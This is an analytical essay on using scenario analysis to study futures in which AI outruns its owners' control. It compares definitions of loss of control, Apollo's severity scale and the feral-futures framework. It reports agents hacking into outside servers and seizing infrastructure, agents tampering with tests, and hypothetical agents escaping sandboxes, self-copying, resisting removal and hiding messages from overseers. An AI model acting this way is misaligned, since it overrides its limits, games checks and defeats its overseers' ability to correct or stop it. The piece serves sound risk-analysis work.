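# Scenario analysis of futures in which AI capability outruns its owners' control

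## Scenarios, forecasts and the question of control

Scenario analysis means describing several plausible courses that events could take. People use it to prepare for futures whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. Military analysts developed it in the 1950s, oil planners made it famous in the 1970s, and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) set out five scenarios for AI up to 2030. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), they range from a slowdown in progress to a take-off.

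Some possible futures involve AI systems that become more capable than their owners can control. The owners are the companies, operators and governments that hold a system and are responsible for directing it. It is hard to study beforehand what could follow from such a loss of control, because nobody has a record of past cases to count. Waiting for a case could defeat the purpose, because some of the outcomes people worry about would leave no chance to try again.

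### Forecast, scenario and plan

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability, that can be scored against later events. For example, an airline's meteorologists might give a 20% chance of storms at a destination. One stormy landing is little evidence of whether their forecasts are accurate, but if they are, storms should turn up about one time in five over several hundred such forecasts.

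The airline's safety staff also work through what would happen if an engine failed halfway across: how much height the aircraft would lose, how far it could still fly, and which runways it could reach. This is a scenario, an internally consistent account of one way the future could go. The staff consider it plausible but don't expect it on any particular flight, so a flight that lands with both engines running doesn't refute it.

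Under ETOPS, the standards for long flights on two-engine aircraft, the plan for an engine failure is built into the route. Crews take a longer path that keeps them near airports where they could land on one engine. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East uses ETOPS as its example of an adaptive strategy, because the detour may be a poor choice while conditions are stable but is worthwhile if an engine fails.

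Practitioners do not always separate forecasts from scenarios. The review *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) counts forecasting techniques among scenario methods because they too produce alternative futures, and it does not consider a narrower definition worth fighting for. Some works are both, such as AI 2027, a narrative from 2025 that attaches dates to its story and so can be checked against events. Whether a work should be judged as a forecast depends on what its writer claimed. It is a mistake to dismiss a scenario because it did not come true, but a writer who gave dates and odds cannot later defend the work as only a scenario.

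Practitioners also sort futures by how seriously they take them. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) describes the usual classes. A possible future is one that might happen, perhaps only with knowledge nobody has yet, as with warp drive. A plausible future could happen given what people now understand of physics and society. A probable future is likely to happen, usually because present trends lead there. Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible one is possible. Preferred futures are the ones people think ought to happen, and they can fall into any of these classes, since someone may want a future that is nearly certain or one that looks absurd.

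All of these are judgements that people make at a particular time, and they change. Voros's standard example is the Apollo 11 Moon landing, which passed through most of the classes, from "preposterous" to "projected", before it happened. Loss of control to AI is also an old idea. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. Much of today's disagreement is about which class the idea belongs in. A sceptic who thinks that dangerous systems would need a discovery nobody has made will call it possible, while a researcher who expects present methods to produce such systems will call it plausible, perhaps probable.

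### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Scenario analysis began in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, wrote out different paths by which a nuclear war with the Soviet Union could come about. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) credits him with convincing the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. Kahn's scenarios resembled the plot synopsis of a play or film, which is what the word "scenario" had meant until then. He insisted that they were hypothetical and did not assign them probabilities.

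Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute, whose *The Use of Scenarios* explains what he and his colleagues wanted from the method. An analyst who writes out a sequence of events in detail has to deal with particulars that are easy to skip in abstract discussion, and begins to see where one decision would change the course of events. Scenarios can also partly make up for missing history by serving as artificial "case histories" where real examples are few, as they are for loss of control of AI.

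The same text answers two objections that still come up. The first is that only a paranoid mind could invent such crises. The text replies that planners have to consider how things go wrong, and that in the real world they often do. The second is that scenarios drift so far from reality that they mislead. The Hudson answer is that nobody can be sure a scenario has departed from a reality that hasn't happened yet, and that a bad scenario is not evidence against the method. That is fair, but it leaves plausibility as the main test of a good scenario, and the text itself warns that history often produces events most observers would have found implausible.

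Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, turned the method into a business tool. In 1965 Shell had installed a planning system, the Unified Planning Machinery, that looked six years ahead and in effect assumed that existing trends would continue. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, wrote that such forecasts are often reasonably accurate, which makes them dangerous because they fail at turning points, when a whole strategy is about to become obsolete. He cited five prominent forecasters whose median prediction in the summer of 1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, when it actually shrank by 1.8%.

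Shell's first scenarios were poor. For its French business, planners combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would liberalise its oil rules or keep them, to produce four scenarios. Managers could not use them, because each pointed to an obvious strategy and the strategies conflicted. Wack concluded that planners needed to separate what was truly uncertain from what was already settled. He gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, an observer knows that something extraordinary will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later.

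His team then looked for causes already at work in the oil market whose effects were still to come. They compared each exporting country's reserves with its ability to spend the income, and found that no country had plenty of both. Those with the most oil had little reason to pump as much as importers wanted, so the team came to regard a supply squeeze and a sharp price rise as close to inevitable, with only the date and size in doubt. To persuade managers who expected steady expansion, the planners also described what would have to happen for it to continue. One version, the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge oil finds everywhere at once, producers willing to run down their reserves to meet demand, and no war or accident to interrupt supply.

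Shell's 1972 scenarios got the mechanism of the disruption right but put it in 1975, about two years after it came with the oil embargo of autumn 1973. That is a good result for a scenario but a mediocre one for a forecast. The scenarios also had less effect inside the company than is often claimed. Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them in the months after managers first saw them, and he concluded that a scenario is useless unless it changes how decision makers see the world.

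The best-known accounts of this episode come from people who worked at Shell. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), written by a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, even so reports that top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the company came close to closing the scenario operation at least three times. One striking success in more than forty years is decent evidence that scenarios can work, but we can't infer much from it about how often they do.

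Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, spread the method beyond Shell. In the late 1980s he and several associates founded Global Business Network (GBN), a consulting firm in the San Francisco Bay area, and his 1991 book *The Art of the Long View* became the standard text. GBN promoted a quick recipe in which planners pick two uncertainties, draw them as the axes of a two-by-two grid, and write a story for each corner. Wilkinson and Kupers say that this grid was never central to Shell's own practice. It also looks much like the French exercise that Wack had found unhelpful. Napier Collyns, a Shell veteran who joined Schwartz at GBN, said in the magazine *strategy+business* that Shell's insights had come from years of research and rewriting, but that the method had shrunk to a workshop of three or four days, after which people went back to business as usual.

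### The quarrel over probabilities

Wilkinson and Kupers write that the American tradition came to attach likelihoods to outcomes, while a French school around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel focused on what should happen. Millett says that Kahn had no use for probabilities. Both accounts can be right, because it was two of Kahn's RAND colleagues, Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon, who devised cross-impact analysis, a technique that uses probabilities. As Millett practised it at the Battelle research institute, a team lists up to 24 factors and gives each one two to four possible outcomes with a starting probability. Experts then judge how far each outcome would help or hinder every other, and software adjusts the probabilities and groups the outcomes into scenarios.

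Planners in the Shell tradition objected that probabilities suggest a precision nobody has, and that once a scenario is labelled "most likely", managers stop reading the others, even though the unlikely one may be the one that matters. Millett, who had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, replied that people never treat scenarios equally anyway. They drift towards the one that suits their company's culture or their hopes, and having to assign probabilities makes them explain why they believe what they believe. His point has some force for AI, where people on every side are strongly drawn to a favourite story. But it depends on people treating the probabilities as provisional opinions and revising them as news comes in, which is a lot to expect of people who see a number in a headline.

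### Risk and deep uncertainty

An airline can estimate its rate of engine failures from years of flying and use that rate to judge how much a detour is worth. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) proposed the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure in this way and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. John Verdon made the same point with dice in a comment on Voros's essay, noting that a player can work out the chance of throwing a one only because they know all the possible outcomes in advance.

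RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or the affected parties do not know, or cannot agree on, which model describes how a system works, what probabilities to put on its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. The control of advanced AI meets all three conditions. Researchers have no shared model of how a system would behave once it was more capable than the people supervising it. On probabilities, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%, but The Korea Times found no widely accepted estimate, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". People also value the outcomes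 differently, and some would accept much slower AI development for a small gain in safety while others would not.

Ordinary forecasting models work poorly here because they treat the way the system works as fixed. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) notes that a modeller can vary the assumptions to get high, medium and low outcomes, but the model still rests on one view of how the whole system operates, which goes out of date over longer periods. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, suggest asking which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. They look for strategies that do tolerably well across a very large number of plausible futures.

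Even under deep uncertainty, some developments can be foreseen. Wack's example was the Ganges, where heavy rain upstream means a flood will follow downstream. A data centre already under construction, or a model that a company has already released for anyone to copy, is closer to rain that has fallen than to weather still to come. Much of the skill in scenario analysis lies in separating what is already under way from what is still uncertain.

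### The AI ideas behind the scenarios

An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps, using tools, with little human input. A person gives it a goal, and the underlying model picks an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result, and repeats this until it judges the job done. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person decides what to do about it, but an agent may act on its own bad answer many times before anyone looks.

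Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise without malice, because developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they can measure, which is only a stand-in for what they want. An agent rewarded for passing a software test may learn to tamper with the test. Misalignment is distinct from misuse, in which the system carries out a user's harmful intentions. News reports often say an agent has "gone rogue" when it acts beyond its assigned task. This term is looser than either, since an agent can overstep through misunderstanding.

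AI systems can also do AI research by writing code, running experiments and proposing new designs. If they did enough of it, each improvement would help to produce the next. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in capability that would follow if this loop ran fast enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. When *r* is below 1, all the doublings together take 12 / (1 − *r*) months, which is 24 months at *r* = 0.5 and ten years at *r* = 0.9. At *r* = 1 progress stays steady, and above 1 it slows down because problems get harder faster than the researchers get better.

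No real process would double for ever, because chips, electricity and the time that experiments take would eventually stop it. Capability also has no single unit to double. But the sum isolates the point on which people disagree. Those who expect an explosion think *r* will stay well below 1 for long enough to matter, while sceptics think bottlenecks will hold it near or above 1. Owners need months to test a system and to find and correct its faults, and a fast loop might not leave them that long.

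The question of control became pressing in 2026. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing, days after OpenAI admitted that its system had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in those cases. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards.

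### The order of the work

GO-Science advises anyone starting a futures project to agree on its scope first. For AI, that means deciding what counts as losing control. Control has already been lost if the term covers every agent that oversteps its instructions, but not if it covers only permanent loss. The next step is to check the methods, because those that rely on past data suit only some futures. The scholars Ramírez and Ravetz classify futures as tame, wild or feral for this purpose.

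Analysts can build a set of contrasting scenarios and write out at least one in enough detail to expose its gaps. In the main trajectories, AI systems take control, human influence erodes slowly, people lose control and then regain it, or people never lose it. Forecasters can then try to put odds on these outcomes, despite doubts about doing so. Analysts can also choose indicators in advance, which are observable signs that events are moving towards one scenario and away from another. If a scenario includes dates, they can score it against what happened. Finally, companies and governments can test their existing plans against the whole set of scenarios, sometimes in exercises where people play the actors, to find out which plans would still lead to a safe outcome.

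## Defining what counts as losing control of an AI system

In November 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. His example was OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The incident almost certainly doesn't count as loss of control under the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, because people stopped the agents.

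Two forecasters using these two meanings could agree on every fact about the incident, yet one could put the chance of "losing control of an AI system by 2030" at 100% and the other at 3%. Scenario writers have the same problem, since a story that one reader takes for the bad outcome will look like a near miss to another.

### What the main definitions require

The Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term loss of control for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". It distinguishes this from the everyday misbehaviour of current systems. It also names three factors that would have to be present: capabilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do harm.

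In the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the test for loss of control was that people had "no clear path to regaining control", which left open whether a slow and ruinously expensive recovery counted. The test now includes such cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, uses the new wording to sort cases by whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible. It adds that an unrecoverable loss need not mean extinction, since people might survive indefinitely in a world where they no longer had any say.

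RAND's definition is broader. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and "potentially catastrophic" consequences. The definition sets no condition about recovery, so a failure that lasted an afternoon could qualify. The word "potentially" is also open to interpretation, since an escape that did little harm might count if it could have ended in disaster. The report calls on governments to agree on a shared definition and notes that there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

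The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 experts, uses a still broader definition. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or ...". Under this definition, the loss of control doesn't have to be harmful or permanent. The word "or" makes the definition ambiguous. Read strictly, it covers only cases where humans can't reliably do any of the three things, but many readers will think that failing at one is enough.

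The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the same ambiguity. It refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that a broad reading would cover a coding system that wiped a production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. They doubt that the drafters meant this, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and such risks must have a significant impact on the EU market. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is harder to read narrowly, because it would count an AI system as out of control if it merely "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators.

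Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in September 2026 that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together that summer in a real system. These are close to the three factors in the Safety Report, but the incident does not meet that report's definition of losing control, because the factors make a loss of control possible without making recovery hard. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but wrote in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

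None of these definitions includes a time limit. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on defence in Eurasia Review, adds one by requiring that accountable people be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's consequential unauthorised actions "within the time the mission requires". In its example, an operator suspends a military logistics system and the screen confirms the order, but another agent keeps issuing changes until it is too late to cancel them safely. Control has failed for that operation, even if the agent stops an hour later. This definition is easier to check than the others because it depends on what happened after an order to stop.

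The way older industries use "loss of control" is little help in choosing between the definitions. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation the term can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, which a pilot may be able to correct. In the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues then reviewed 130 works on AI risk from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and applied three filters. A passage counted as a scenario if it gave a detailed story of the events leading to an outcome, or a detailed argument for how an AI system could cause one. A scenario counted as loss of control if it fitted the definition in any of four documents: the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 Safety Report, or the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities whose wording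 is close to the Safety Report's. Forty scenarios passed the first two filters. Of these, 12 had outcomes concrete enough for the team to estimate their economic cost, either from published figures for a similar event or by a rough calculation of its own.

Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Of the other eight, two involve damage to critical infrastructure and two involve engineered pandemics. The remaining four are a war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

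The authors wanted to place each scenario by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They used economic cost as a stand-in for both and converted it to a logarithmic scale:

position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 sits at 0 on the scale and a cost of $550 trillion at 100, and each tenfold increase moves a scenario up by about 7 points. The lower of two boundaries is $1.4 billion, at 62 on the scale. It is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion in losses at which a 2011 US government risk assessment classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

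These boundaries separate three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain, as with the wiped database. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people eventually contain it. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people take the systems offline while the AI resists removal. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and its main example is extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict and none was a deviation.

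The biggest weakness is that one cost estimate sets both axes, so every scenario falls on the diagonal and the graph effectively has one dimension. The paper describes severity and persistence as close to equivalent for the 12 scenarios it plots. That may be true of those 12, but the method can't represent an event that is very expensive and soon over, or one that does modest harm and never ends. A takeover that left the economy growing would also look mild on this scale.

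The cost filter also affects the sample. The paper acknowledges that the cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate, which may help explain why extinction makes up a third of the cases. It excludes human disempowerment because the outcome is too uncertain for its method.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also infers from its empty bottom category that "loss of control" does not cover small failures. This inference is weaker than it looks, because people who write about the future of AI have little reason to describe a minor accident. It has some support, since the Hawley–Blumenthal wording was broad enough to let small failures through the second filter, and still none appeared among the final 12. The paper says that the boundaries between degrees are not exact, and it presents the degrees as a vocabulary for policymakers, who would apply different legal duties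 to each. The degrees are useful for that, but they are a poor guide to which outcomes are likely, because they reflect what people chose to write about.

### Losing control without any AI gaining it

All these definitions start from an AI system that people fail to manage. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals whose outcome is not already certain, and to reliably achieve them. On this view, control over machines matters only as a means for people to get what they want, and it is not always enough, just as a farmer with a great harvest will still go hungry if he can't cook.

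On one account, a person, company or country needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set and revise its goals. It needs a working loop in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way (requisite variety). And its parts must have goals that fit the overall one well enough. If control depends on all four, the failure of any one can end it, even if whatever caused the failure holds no power afterwards.

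Suppose a water company relies on an AI system to summarise its sensor readings, and the system begins to produce plausible but false summaries. Engineers open the wrong valves and half the city loses its supply. The company has lost control of the water, though the AI system hasn't gained it. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superhuman ability can cause people to lose control, and that this has long been possible. They also think that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system.

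The definition is so broad that a drought or a bank run could count as a loss of control. Something would qualify every year, so it is nearly useless for a forecast question. It is more useful to a scenario writer. Chin and colleagues complain that other authors often imply that losing control of an AI system leads to losing control of the world, without showing concretely how. A writer who has to name the goal people can no longer reach, and the part of the process that failed, will find it harder to leave out that explanation.

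### Whose control, and who gave it up

Chin and colleagues also argue that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its agents and, according to Russell, of part of its own infrastructure, but humanity kept control of its future. If criminals stole a model and ran it for their own purposes, the owner would have lost control of it. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, this would not be a loss of control, because the criminals would be directing the system and so it would not be outside "anyone's control".

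An owner's loss of control becomes humanity's when nobody else can step in, including cloud providers, other companies and governments. How likely that is depends partly on how far a failure spreads before outsiders notice it. The UN panel found that a failure at one company can spread to others, including abroad, and that each company or government sees too few incidents to recognise every new pattern. Stix and colleagues add that events in a single country could start a strict loss of control that affects every nation.

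People can also give control away. Bengio and colleagues define active loss of control as AI systems undermining human control, and passive loss as people relying on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their control weakens. Their section on loss of control covers only the active kind, but they discuss scenarios similar to the passive kind under human autonomy. There they describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when correction took extra effort. They also cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided fell by about 6% after several months of AI-assisted work. Both results suggest how an institution could lose control without any AI system resisting, though neither shows that this has happened. Researchers call the large-scale version gradual disempowerment.

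Real incidents can involve both lapses by the owners and misaligned behaviour by the AI. The UN panel concluded from the July incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to words like "rogue" because investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour may overlook the managers who chose the conditions it ran in. That warning is fair, but the agents' behaviour still matters for deciding what to fix. The panel's brief distinguishes ordinary mistakes, which a more competent system makes less often, from misalignment, which greater competence can make worse, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are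 'Unraveling'*.

### Three cases under five definitions

Three invented cases show where the definitions part ways.

- **The escape.** During a test, an agent gets out of its restricted environment and spends four days inside two other companies' servers. Staff then find it and shut down every copy. The clean-up costs $40 million.
- **The copies.** An agent copies itself onto rented and hacked computers around the world. Police and cloud companies delete copies as they find them but never get them all. The copies send spam and do about $50 million of damage a year.
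- **The dependent government.** Over fifteen years a government hands its tax, benefits and hospital scheduling to AI systems that do as instructed. The officials who understood the work retire. Parliament then votes for a new benefit, and nobody left can specify the change or check that it worked. Switching the systems off would stop payments to millions of people.

| | The escape | The copies | The dependent government |
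|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No | Yes, read literally | No, because the loss is passive |
| Somani and colleagues | Arguable | Probably | Doubtful |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Yes, for four days | Yes | Depends on how one reads "or" |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation by cost, worse by persistence | Outside the scheme |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes for the companies, no for humanity | Yes for the owner, barely for humanity | Yes |

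The escape counts as a loss of control under the panel's definition, even though staff could have stopped the agent on the first day if they had noticed it. The definition includes the word "reliably", and an ability that depends on luck in noticing is not reliable. For Somani and colleagues, whether the escape counts depends on how bad the four days could have been, which the people involved may never know.

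The copies show the flaw in Apollo's scale. At $50 million a year, their damage would take 28 years to reach $1.4 billion, so by cost they count as a deviation. That category is meant for events that are easy to contain, and nobody can contain the copies. Bengio and colleagues' wording fits this case, although the harm is far below the severe outcomes they had in mind.

The definitions differ most on the dependent government. The systems obey, so oversight has not obviously failed to constrain them. People can stop them in principle but can't reliably direct them, which meets the panel's definition only if failing one of its three tests is enough. Regaining control would be extremely costly, yet Bengio and colleagues set such cases aside. Chin and colleagues would call it a clear loss of control, since parliament has a goal it can no longer achieve. A forecaster who used the Safety Report's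 definition could therefore expect this future and still give a very low probability of losing control.

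## Judging whether past data can guide the analysis

After analysts define loss of control, they have to decide whether records of past events can help them study it, as records of engine failures help an airline plan routes. If records of AI incidents were as useful, analysts would have little need for scenarios.

Rafael Ramírez, a scenario planner at Oxford's Saïd Business School, and Jerome Ravetz, an Oxford philosopher of science, suggested a way to judge whether past data can guide an analysis in their 2011 paper "Feral futures: Zen and aesthetics". They sort futures into tame, wild and feral.

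### Tame, wild and feral futures

Past data justify people's expectations in a tame future, as they do for car insurance, but past experience no longer helps in a wild future, where people should expect surprises. *Don't confuse risk and uncertainty* reports that Ramírez classed Brexit as wild because it had never happened before and nobody had data on its effects.

A feral future begins when something people believe they have tamed gets out of control. The name comes from domestic animals that escape and live without owners. Mechanical Dolphin's *Our feral future* quotes Ramírez and Ravetz: "All feral futures are anthropogenic." They reason that only people tame things, and that people then weaken, move, damage or destroy whatever kept them tame.

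They also say that the resulting situation "could not have occurred in the wild". Suppose engineers build a levee along a river, families move onto the flood plain behind it, and the council stops maintaining the levee. When it breaks, the flood does far more damage than the untouched river would have done, because nobody would have built houses there without the levee. Finch and Mahon (2022), in *Facing the Strategic Sublime*, give a real example from Turkmenistan, where Soviet engineers looking for oil in 1971 struck a cavity full of gas and lit the gas to burn it off. The fire was still burning half a century later.

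The class of a situation affects what people should do. Ramírez and Ravetz argue that people who treat a feral situation as tame may make it worse, since they are responding to a situation that no longer exists. Treating it as wild doesn't work either, because human actions keep changing it. People have to learn quickly and, more urgently, unlearn what they thought they knew.

The border between wild and feral is blurry. People caused Brexit too, yet Ramírez calls it wild. The difference seems to be whether anyone thought they already had the situation under control.

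### Three Mile Island and the subprime crisis

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve had opened to release rising pressure in the cooling system, and it stuck open. The operators saw a control-room light go out and concluded that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

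Cooling water was now escaping. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor core, so they judged it by the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser, which was rising. They had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were keeping the core covered. Nobody realised for more than two hours that the valve was open, and about half the core melted.

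In Ramírez and Ravetz's reading of the accident, the operators assumed their manual described what was happening and found out too late that their responses were making it worse. Cutting back the pumps would have made sense in the accident they thought they were having. In *Canaries in the Mind*, Wilkinson and Ramírez (2010) attribute this kind of mistake to anchoring, the habit of interpreting new signs through a familiar case. People who do this look in the manual for something that fits and usually find it.

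The subprime mortgage crisis began with earlier attempts at improvement. Lenders created subprime mortgages to help people who previously could not afford a house buy one. The US government repealed the Glass-Steagall rules, which had separated ordinary banking from riskier trading. Banks packaged loans into securities and traded contracts that paid out if borrowers defaulted. These products were meant to spread risk, but Wilkinson and Ramírez argue that they also concentrated it.

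Financial risk models depended on historical data, and nobody checked whether the data still applied after these changes. For instance, a default rate from years when lenders kept their loans is of little use for predicting defaults on loans that a lender intends to sell within weeks.

The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's banking regulator, had thought of the right scenario. In 2007 it published one in which mounting arrears, particularly on subprime loans, led to larger credit losses. A few months later Northern Rock, a bank that had grown by relying on easy borrowing from other banks, failed. Wilkinson and Ramírez don't know whether its managers had never considered such conditions or had dismissed them as unlikely.

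The two cases support different parts of the theory. Three Mile Island is good evidence that a standard response can worsen a situation that has gone feral. The subprime crisis shows how attempts to improve a system can make it feral, but Wilkinson and Ramírez leave open whether governments' emergency decisions, such as letting Lehman Brothers fail, then made the crisis worse.

### Applying the idea to AI

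After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramírez, in *Is AI becoming feral?*, applied the idea of going feral to AI. They define feral as something that was tame, slipped out of control and "became worse than wild", like the imported goats that destroyed the vegetation of islands. They do not declare AI feral, and they cite a colleague who thinks fears of an AI-driven cyber catastrophe are overdone.

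The main historical example is printing. Johannes Gutenberg wanted to replace handwritten books. A few decades later, printers were producing cheap pamphlets, which Martin Luther used to spread his attack on the Church. Reformers printed Bibles in languages that ordinary people could read, and religious reform contributed to political revolt. The early users of the press could not have predicted or contained any of this. The state eventually brought the vernacular Bible under control when King James I of England commissioned an official version under royal and Church supervision.

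Their other example is the telegraph, which spread along railway lines in the 1840s and crossed the Atlantic within about 20 years. It helped international finance grow, along with a repeating cycle of speculation and collapse. The telegraph worked as its operators wanted, but the financial system around it became less stable.

These examples fit a slow loss of human influence better than they fit an agent escaping from a test. A printing press has no goals, so its effects came from how people used it. The comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because nearly 90 years passed between Luther's theses and King James's commission.

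Ravetz and colleagues argue that standard risk analysis would treat each strange behaviour as a familiar model-safety problem and respond with more tests and controls. This could make people confident while they missed interactions between agents, markets, infrastructure and institutions. A hurried patch might also move the behaviour somewhere less visible. If a developer blocked the channel that agents used to exchange messages, for example, the agents might leave notes for each other in shared files. Ravetz and colleagues present this as a danger and don't report a case of it happening.

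They recommend including critics, treating weak signals as possible evidence, rehearsing scenarios that established risk models don't cover, and choosing interventions that people can monitor and reverse. Reversibility is the easiest of these to check. For example, a company can withdraw an agent's access to its payment system in an afternoon, but it can't quickly rehire the accounts department that the agent replaced.

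AI seems to fall into more than one class. A restricted test environment is an attempt at taming, so "feral" fits a system that escapes from one well. Nobody has tamed a system far more capable than today's, so "wild" better describes such a system, at least until its owners believe they control it.

### Zen and aesthetics as working habits

Ravetz and colleagues use "Zen" to mean loosening one's attachment to the labels, models and professional identities that made a system look manageable. Their 2011 paper illustrates this with Pierre Wack's work at Shell, where one scenario put oil at $10 a barrel. The price was so far outside the industry's expectations that managers could no more grasp it than hear the sound of one hand clapping, a well-known Zen riddle. At an AI company, a team that has labelled an odd test result a "bug" might practise this loosening by dropping the label for an hour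 and listing other possible causes.

"Aesthetic" attention means noticing unexpected patterns and uncomfortable signals before anyone can turn them into reliable metrics. *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, by Eidinow and Ramírez, describes it as knowledge that comes largely through sensing and feeling, and that affects how people frame a problem before they put it into words. In one of its examples, Spain's economics minister, Luis de Guindos, tried in 2013 to stop a senior official at the Bank of Spain, the central bank, from becoming president of the commercial banks' association. He objected that the move was not "estético" ("aesthetic"), rather than alleging a conflict of interest.

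The story shows both the use and the weakness of the habit. De Guindos had noticed something that deserved attention, but people online mocked his choice of word, and the association elected the official unanimously. An engineer who feels that an agent's logs have become oddly tidy may just be tired, or may be the first to notice a serious problem.

Involving more people can help sort good hunches from bad ones. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) argue that when uncertainty or the stakes are high, traditional scientific methods are ineffective by themselves, and an "extended peer community" of everyone with a stake in the issue should help check the quality of the evidence. *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability* (Ravetz, 2006) traces the approach to a criticism of probabilistic risk analysis, which calculates the chance of an accident from the failure rates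 of parts and people.

### Why AI's record is a poor guide

A reference class is the set of past cases from which an analyst takes a base rate. Knight thought true uncertainty usually arises because a situation is too unusual for anyone to assemble such a set. For loss of control over AI, analysts could choose industrial accidents, invasive species, new technologies or colonial conquests. Each would give a very different rate, and nobody can test which choice is right.

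A poor choice of past data can do harm. In 2019 an international index ranked the UK second out of 195 countries for its ability to prevent and mitigate pandemics. The UK's plans assumed influenza, while several Asian governments had based theirs on the more lethal SARS outbreak. According to Mechanical Dolphin, British scientists did not model a Chinese-style lockdown early in the Covid-19 pandemic because they assumed it would never be politically acceptable, but the UK soon had a lockdown.

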